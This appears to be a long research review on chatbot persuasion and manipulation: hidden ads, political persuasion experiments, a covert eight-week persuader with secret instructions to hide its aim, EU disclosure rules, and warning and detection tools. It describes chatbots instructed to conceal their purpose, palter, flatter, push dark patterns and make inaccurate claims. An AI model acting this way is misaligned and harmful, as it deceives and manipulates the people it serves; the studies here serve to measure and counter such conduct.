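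The study's best-known figure comes from the paper's introduction, which states that 49.15% of participants "did not notice any ads" even with a label. The figure appears to come from a question about the "Sponsored" link, which 29 people in the labelled groups said they hadn't noticed. Those people may still have noticed the adverts, since someone could easily overlook a small link but recognise the third mention of the same shoe brand as a plug.

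At most four people clicked the link. About 18 instead questioned the chatbot about the adverts, and many of them told it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise. The chatbot said no, and the person complained of being misled by a "technically true thing". No real company had paid, so the reply was much like paltering, which means misleading someone with a true statement.

In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, a popular account of the work, Tang and Shin (2026) write that the adverts influenced people's choices about products and that many users preferred the replies containing them. The experiment supports both claims only loosely. Participants bought nothing, and the evidence of influence is mostly their own reports, plus the 27 people who asked the chatbot about an advertised product. Each person used only one chatbot and so could not compare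 it with another. The evidence of a preference is that one small group gave higher ratings than other small groups did.

Opinions became more negative once the survey raised the subject of advertising. When asked about benefits and drawbacks, 26 of the 179 participants brought up manipulation in their own words, and more would probably have agreed with the word if the survey had offered it. In both experiments, people were content with a chatbot that promoted products until someone pointed out the promotion. Salvi and colleagues provide better evidence on people's choices, while Tang and colleagues better explain what people think they are looking at when they miss an advert.

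### Advertising in chatbots on the market

Neither experiment used a commercial chatbot's own advertising. Microsoft began running adverts in Bing Chat, now Copilot, in 2023, and Google has tested them in its chatbot, according to Tang and Shin. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, and users may never connect those adverts with their conversations.

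OpenAI launched adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that the adverts now run in 89 countries and that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

These adverts appear on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they are always "clearly labeled as sponsored", are visually separate from the answer, and do not influence it. They usually sit below the reply, and a format from October also shows them while ChatGPT is generating an image. Users on the free plan can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI also says on its help page that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" the replies,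 and that the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans carry no adverts.

If that description is accurate, ChatGPT's adverts differ from both experiments in the respect that mattered most, because the model that writes the answer isn't promoting the products. The closest comparison is placement in chat, which barely changed what readers chose. Quoting the 61.2% as the effect of advertising in ChatGPT would therefore be wrong. But users have to trust that the adverts are kept separate from the answers. They can see a label under an answer but not whether commercial interests influenced the answer itself, and few readers in the bookshop could tell when they had.

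In September, OpenAI began testing a format that is closer to the experiments. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an advert. These users have good reason to expect a sales pitch, much like the readers who saw a warning and labels. More than half of those readers chose a promoted book. But they were picking from five titles offered by an assistant that appeared to serve the whole shop, and people may be more guarded with a chatbot that openly represents one company.

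## Political persuasion in a single conversation and over eight weeks

In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, the chatbot could promote a book in every conversation because readers had come for one. A chatbot with a political aim has fewer chances to persuade, because people mostly ask chatbots about other things. Most researchers avoid this problem by paying people to discuss a political issue, which shows how persuasive a chatbot can be once the subject has come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people use an assistant for their own purposes and had it argue only when a conversation gave it an opportunity. Over eight weeks, this changed opinions about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did.

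### One conversation about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on open persuasion, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. The paper counts these as participants, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of people at a little over 42,000.

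Participants rated their agreement with statements about a British political issue from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model to argue for one of 707 positions, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Across all the persuasive conditions, opinions moved an average of 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for.

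A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points. Using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training added 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o with about the same size but different post-training differed by 3.5 points. Instructing the model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from human campaigners, arguing from the listener's own moral values and "deep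 canvassing" (a long, sympathetic exchange of experiences), did worse than the basic instruction.

### Why dense information persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. When instructed to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models that companies had already post-trained.

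In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) list three possible reasons why more claims persuade more, but say that their data can't separate them. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two would be persuasion by reasons, but the third is a mental shortcut, and a chatbot that exploited it would be closer to manipulation.

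The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or the length of its replies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction in an experiment on the minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants, and found that overall it did no better than a plain request to persuade. With GPT-4.1 it did clearly worse, raising the share of people who took the chatbot's side by 12.7 percentage points instead of 17.1, but with three models from other companies it did slightly better. Some newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being told to.

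### More claims, more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the *Science* conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Of the newer GPT-4o's claims, 62% were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions.

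Those percentages understate the change, because the number of claims also rose. Ten claims at 78% accuracy contain about two false ones, whereas 25 claims at 62% contain nine or ten. The listener also hears about twice as many true claims, so the fact-heavy conversation does not necessarily leave people worse informed.

Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

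The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more persuasive. That is a weak test because the increase was so small. But across all the conditions, false claims also added no persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

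If that explanation is right, the falsehoods are errors rather than deception, because the chatbots were told to give facts. A campaign that knew about the trade-off and still chose the most persuasive settings would be harder to excuse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that chatbots allowed to lie can also draw people towards conspiracy theories.

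### AI against debaters and canvassers

A nine-point shift is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same setting. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people in four experiments comprising 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy issues.

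| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, so adding across the rows doesn't give exactly the same AI figure each time. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

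The gap disappeared when the researchers shortened and delayed the AI's replies. These normally averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With replies of about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and how much they had learned fell most, while ratings of feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

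So the AI's advantage was mainly quantity. The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It also has little bearing on practical risk, since no campaign would slow its chatbot to human speed. The platform didn't allow copying and pasting, and a human campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might close some of the gap.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards they could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more on average, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The paper correctly describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is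 imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap between the AI and the canvassers is a more reliable result. The stakes were tiny, and when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on giving.

The changes in opinion also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect.

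Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. When the researchers asked how far the partner had "lied or made things up", the answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely linked to false claims as to true ones. Participants don't seem to have had even a rough sense of which partners were unreliable, although a listener can hardly check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

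Chatbots have also become more persuasive than political advertising in direct comparisons. When Chen and colleagues tested arguments for giving illegal immigrants lower college fees, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found no such advantage with an older model. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and the conversation ran to about seven exchanges.

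### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

All these participants had agreed to discuss whatever subject the researchers chose. Velez and colleagues studied what happens without such an agreement. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice, file uploads and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks in the summer of 2026 getting used to the assistant, and their trust in it rose. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

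The covert group of 1,422 people used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The assistant was told to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. A control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without the instructions. The remaining 632 people did too, but at the end of the study they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. All participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

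Basic income suited the purpose because many Americans have no firm opinion about it and it relates to many everyday topics. At the end, the researchers measured opinion with three questions on five-point scales.

| Compared with control | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
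| Change in support in an imagined referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Assistant "trying to persuade me" | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Assistant or conversation "felt biased" | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The covert shift was barely statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered test, which covered only movement in the intended direction. Plausible values for the shift range from zero to 0.069 SD. The one-percentage-point gain in the imagined referendum could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain.

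### Why the covert arguments did so little

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic questions on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study. Overall, the assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

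The mentions were also short. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A second model also deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention looked forced. Given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about the number of claims, a sentence or two at the end of an answer about mortgages was unlikely to have much effect.

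Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of seeing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who saw such an argument, the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 SD. That is twice the overall figure but only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

More exposure didn't bring more change, either. Using conversations from before the covert phase, the researchers predicted how many openings each person would give the assistant to persuade them. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but changed no more. But even the higher average is under two conversations in eight weeks, so this is little evidence of what twenty would do.

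Secrecy alone doesn't seem to have prevented persuasion. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to emphasise social media's benefits for mental health. These participants moved 0.17 SD towards the positive view compared with those whose assistant gave a balanced account, and 0.10 SD of that remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion evidently can work when the user is discussing the topic anyway, as it did in the bookshop.

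The timing of the measurements also favours the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas someone in the covert group might have last seen basic income mentioned three weeks earlier. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.10 SD. Velez and colleagues caution that this figure shouldn't be treated as causal, because these people may differ from the rest. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the open conversation's effect lasted. If it faded as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* experiments, around 0.14 SD would have remained after a month, which is still four times the overall covert effect.

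### What the covert group noticed

At the end of the study, participants rated their agreement with statements about the assistant on a five-point scale. The covert group agreed more than the control group that the assistant was "trying to persuade me" (by 0.128 SD, or 0.131 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD, or 0.122 points). After the open conversation, the corresponding differences were 1.55 and 1.28 SD, about twelve and eleven times as large.

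The covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the other participants did (their average was 0.026 SD higher, which is well within chance) and sent about as many messages. But they were less willing than the control group to keep using the assistant or to recommend it to a friend, by 0.113 SD in each case. All four differences are only just statistically significant after adjustment for the number of questions. The researchers added these questions to their plan shortly before the final survey and treat the results as exploratory.

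Some people may have found the assistant slightly tiresome without concluding that it was dishonest, for example if they asked for help with a budget and got a remark about basic income. The statement about persuasion didn't name a subject, so people who agreed with it hadn't necessarily identified basic income as the cause the assistant was covertly promoting.

The 0.13 is an average rise in points on the scale, not the share of users who noticed. Among 1,000 users, an average rise of 0.131 points could mean that 131 each answered one point higher, moving from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree". It could also mean that about 44 became thoroughly suspicious and answered three points higher, while everyone else noticed nothing. Some users may even have become less suspicious, which would have offset increases among a larger number of others. Since 40% of the group never encountered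 the subject, any real recognition was among the other 60%, whose average rise would then have been about 0.22 points.

The published figures are differences between averages, not the share of each group that agreed, and even those shares would include false alarms. It would be better to ask people what the assistant had been promoting, as Salvi and colleagues did with the books.

Participants may have recognized the persuasion somewhat more easily than they would have in ordinary life. They knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, and the weekly surveys included a question about basic income. Ordinary users would not have the clue of seeing this unusual policy in a survey and then again in an answer about rent.

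As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, noticing persuasion did little to protect people from it. People who had the open conversation were far more likely than the covert group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet their views moved about ten times as far. Warnings do reduce persuasion in some experiments, however.

### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary use. The experiments guarantee that participants receive a persuasive message, which people outside a study may never do. Politics rarely comes up in ordinary use. They cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. A company could make its chatbot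 raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would then be more likely to notice and leave.

Simon similarly argues that attention is harder to get than agreement. He also reports an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which is a saving but not a drastic one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no sign of effective AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how some campaigns tried AI text messaging, sometimes to persuade. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people per 100,000 targeted. His evidence from the election results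 is much weaker. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising yet did worse than the polls predicted, but adverts aren't conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

However, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described the effects measured in the *Science* paper as probably conservative, because real exposure is "continuous, immersive, and cumulative". The eight-week experiment offers little support for this. In weekly surveys, the covert group's opinions never differed detectably from the other groups', and the gap did not clearly grow. But people in the covert group had on average only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so their exposure was far from immersive.

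Velez and colleagues list limitations that could make their results either overstate or understate persuasion in real life. They chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, paid people to use the assistant, and added features that created openings for persuasion, all of which should have made persuasion easier. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But their instructions were deliberately restrained. A determined company could also train a model to be persuasive, which worked well in the *Science* experiments, or feed it slanted sources. Participants had also used the assistant for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, while many people have relied on theirs for years.

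Chatbots may also have more openings to persuade near elections, when persuasion matters most. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that Americans mainly ask Claude for political information, not recommendations, and ask for more of it near elections. When a user asks a factual question about a ballot measure, a chatbot can give a slanted answer without having to raise the subject itself. The eight-week experiment didn't test that situation, which is more like the social media trial than a passing mention of basic income.

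Small effects can matter too. Suppose a quarter of the voters in a referendum used a covertly slanted chatbot and 1% of those users switched from no to yes. The yes vote would rise by a quarter of a percentage point and the gap between the sides would change by half a point, which could decide only a very close vote. Velez and colleagues make the same general point about close elections, though their data are also compatible with no effect on votes.

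Opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points but moved support for the petition by only 0.15 SD. The chatbot instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the instruction to use facts produced the fewest. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. A chatbot that changed few minds could therefore still influence politics by getting one side's supporters to act. However, these chatbots asked openly, and signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

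A company that secretly tried any of this would leave evidence in the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in slant. Auditors would detect a persistent lean across many topics more easily than two persuasive sentences in one conversation out of thirty.

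## Labels and warnings that tell users what a chatbot is or what it wants

An audit can expose a slanted chatbot only after people have started using it, but a notice on the screen could help them while they are still making up their minds. Since 2 August 2026, European law has required a notice that makes clear the user is talking to an AI. The rule doesn't require disclosure of what the chatbot has been instructed to achieve, although recent experiments suggest that this information makes much more difference.

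### What Article 50 requires

The first paragraph of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design AI systems so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. Providers are the companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name. The notice must be clear and appear no later than the first interaction. The only general exception applies when this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

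Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, but riskier uses, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions, will probably need reminders as well. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission reads the "obvious" exception narrowly, because people can know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. The European Commission (2026) approved the text on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

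The European Commission also says the notice should help people make informed decisions about a chatbot's output, avoid relying on it too much and "calibrate their trust". This assumes that some users don't know they are talking to an AI, and that finding out changes how much they believe it.

Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should also disclose whom they are acting for. But a user who knows that a chatbot represents a housing campaign may still not know that the campaign has told it to change their mind.

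### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the reasoning behind the rule in the week before it took effect. Each of their 1,500 British participants discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers gave the chatbot the most effective of the fact-based persuasion instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* experiments. They also chose policies on which those experiments had found relatively large effects, so that a notice would have plenty of persuasion to reduce.

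A third of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. Another third got an identity disclosure, which told them they were talking to an AI. They first saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and had to keep it open for at least ten seconds. Banners above and below the chat repeated the message throughout the conversation.

The rest got an intent disclosure, a notice of what the chatbot has been told to achieve. They saw the same card with the added statement "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide its purpose. The chatbot wasn't told which notice people had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

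| | No notice | Identity disclosure | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Said they had talked with an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed in at least one message | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived (1–7 scale) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

### How to show that a label does nothing much

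An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If they don't, there may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to find one. The data on the "Sponsored" label in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop did not rule out zero, so either explanation is possible.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that two groups differ by more than a negligible amount unless the data show otherwise. They set the limit for a negligible difference at 3.7 points, then ran one test to rule out a larger reduction and another to rule out a larger increase. Both tests had to succeed for the label's effect to count as negligible.

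After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the difference between the identity disclosure and no notice was 0.06 points. Plausible values ranged from a reduction of 1.97 points to an increase of 2.08, well inside the limits. The label could therefore have reduced persuasion by up to about two points, or roughly a sixth of the total, but not by half.

The most likely reason is that, even without the label, 98% of people knew they were talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that the polished, fact-heavy replies made this obvious. A label might be more informative on social media, where people often can't tell who or what wrote a message, but it wouldn't necessarily make the message less persuasive. They cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations changed people's beliefs about equally whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human.

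### Remembering a label that wasn't there

Of the people who were not shown a notice, 29.5% still remembered an AI label. They may have assumed there was one because they had talked to an AI and AI products usually carry a label. Asking people if they saw a label is therefore a risky way to measure whether it works.

False recall has little effect on this experiment's result. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% said they remembered it. If 29.5% of those who had missed or forgotten it would have said so anyway, about 97% actually remembered it ((97.8 − 29.5) ÷ (100 − 29.5)). But if half of a company's users said in a survey that they remembered a label, the same correction would reduce the share to 29%.

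Far fewer people falsely remembered the less familiar notice, the intent disclosure. Only 1.4% of people in the identity group falsely reported seeing one, while 79.1% of those who had seen one remembered it.

### What the intent disclosure changed

The intent disclosure cut the average shift by about half. Compared with the identity disclosure, the adjusted reduction was 6.8 points, with plausible values from 4.4 to 9.3, and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies. People who saw the intent disclosure were 0.71 points more aware of the persuasion on a seven-point scale, and they reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments. They also found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't detectably angrier.

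Participants who saw the notice wrote slightly more messages than the group without one, apparently because some of them stayed to argue. In a real campaign, however, many people might close the window as soon as they read the notice. The experiment couldn't measure this because participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat.

It is also unclear which part of the notice reduced persuasion. The notice disclosed the chatbot's aim, its methods and that someone had ordered it to conceal both its aim and its attempts to persuade. Such an order reflects badly on a campaign. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose, so its notice might reduce persuasion less.

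### A warning about chatbots in general

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that could apply to any chatbot, unlike an intent disclosure, which has to describe a particular one. The warning stated that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. It goes well beyond the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, because it raises the possibility that the output is meant to persuade.

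The two experiments had 3,208 American participants in total. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The warning clearly reduced the chatbot's influence, but only by 1.8 points (plausible range 0.7 to 2.9) on a 100-point scale that combined opinions with a choice between two charities.

The second experiment provides weaker evidence. Its 1,216 participants discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, but this narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), so the warning may have had no effect. A more specific warning, which also named the side the chatbot would argue for, reduced the shift by 3.5 points and narrowly met the threshold (p = 0.046). The two warnings did not differ significantly, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that they work equally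 well. More people dropped out when assigned a warning (10.3% and 11.6%, compared with 7.9% without one), although chance could explain this.

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 36.8% to 59.5%. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, which depends heavily on how the results are averaged. When averaged in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift in opinion in the groups without a warning. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so a quarter isn't a better estimate.

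Another problem could instead make the percentage understate the share of persuasion that the warning removed. The chatbot argued against the initial view of everyone who had a clear one, and the study had no group without a persuasive conversation. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them, so some of the measured shift may not have been persuasion.

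Trust in generative AI as a whole fell only 0.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, with a warning than without one. That difference could be chance, and the data make a difference of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. So people seem to have become warier of political arguments from a chatbot without turning against AI as a whole.

A warning about a chatbot's behaviour doesn't always do much to reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with and flatter the user. A basic AI label made no detectable difference to how people saw the chatbot. Explicit warnings about sycophancy made it seem less objective, but had only a limited effect on people's susceptibility to its advice, and they felt just as understood.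 People who learn that a chatbot is arguing for one side can think of counterarguments, but this may be harder when the chatbot has taken their side.

### Tools that mark manipulation during a chat

A notice at the start doesn't show which messages deserve suspicion. Two research teams built tools that mark them as they appear.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) put an animated dog beside the chat window. It barked when a separate AI model detected one of five "dark patterns", or manipulative design tricks, including flattery and bias towards a brand. The 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then prepare a work presentation. The chatbot used these tricks in 10 of its 28 turns, each time just before a decision. For example, it praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative.

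Without the tool, people followed the chatbot's steer 71.7% of the time. With warnings they could dismiss, they followed it 53.7% of the time, and the share choosing the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. When people had to type a reply to each warning before continuing, they followed the steer 63.0% of the time, which was not clearly different from either of the other two rates. Two other groups received a briefing beforehand and followed the steer about 60% of the time. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that live warnings work better than a briefing.

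People who saw the dismissable warnings resisted manipulation more, but were not measurably better at recognising it. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, and 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. Those who saw the warnings were no more likely to flag one, and did not rate dark patterns as more present afterwards. Flagging may be a poor measure here, since people have little reason to report a message that a warning has already pointed out, but this explains the ratings less easily.

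*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, by Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), tested a tool that explained much more. 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on the manipulative replies, and could open a reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

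Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the tool and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. On a seven-point scale, people with the tool also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 compared with 4.30) and were less inclined to think that the chatbot had good intentions (3.51 compared with 5.02). To some extent they were repeating what the tags had told them, and the ratings don't show whether they could recognise another manipulative chatbot without the tool.

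People often resisted the chatbot without saying so. Among people with the tool, 40.5% of messages contained no pushback, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. A company that searched its chat logs for complaints would therefore miss most of the effect.

### Would people resist good information too?

The main objection to warnings is that they may make people suspicious of everything. In their review, Pfänder and Altay found that people already err towards doubting true news, and a warning could make this worse.

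Testing whether a warning helps people tell a misleading chatbot from an accurate one requires measuring the influence of both, with and without the warning. Suppose a warning reduced the misleading chatbot's influence by six points. If it also reduced the accurate chatbot's influence by six points, it would only have made people harder to convince. If it reduced the accurate chatbot's influence by only one point, people would have become better at telling the two apart.

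None of these experiments made that comparison, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Orchinik and Rand, and Smith and colleagues all used chatbots that tried to steer every participant. Orchinik and Rand's result on trust is reassuring but indirect, because people can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a correct answer. They call for research on persuasion that benefits people. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, general trust in AI fell in both groups after they learned about the manipulation. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had used the tool, which hints at some spillover.

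The AI Watchdog experiment came closest to testing whether warnings also make people less willing to accept ordinary suggestions, because most of the chatbot's turns were ordinary help and some of those also led to choices. The detector often flagged these turns by mistake. In the group with dismissable warnings, it flagged about 13 turns per person, about four of which the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. Less willingness to accept ordinary suggestions would be a drawback of the warnings, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted compliance only on turns where the chatbot was steering people.

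People can reasonably discount some true information, though. A campaign's chatbot can present only the facts that suit the campaign, so a listener who knows this has good reason to give them less weight, even if each one is correct. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants may have discounted the information for this reason. The same reaction would be harmful if a health service openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination. People who saw the intent disclosure also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, so a public body might hesitate to disclose its intent.

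### Familiar notices and dishonest ones

All these experiments measured people's first encounter with a notice or tool, in a single session. People tend to stop noticing messages they see every day, and the European Commission acknowledges this risk of "banner blindness" in its guidelines. It advises reminders in riskier settings, which keep people aware but also make the notice more familiar. Smith and colleagues dropped a permanent panel from their design after people in early interviews found it overwhelming, and kept only one compulsory notice. False alarms like the dog's would probably make people stop paying attention sooner. An experiment as long as Velez and colleagues' eight-week study could show whether a warning still has any effect in the second month.

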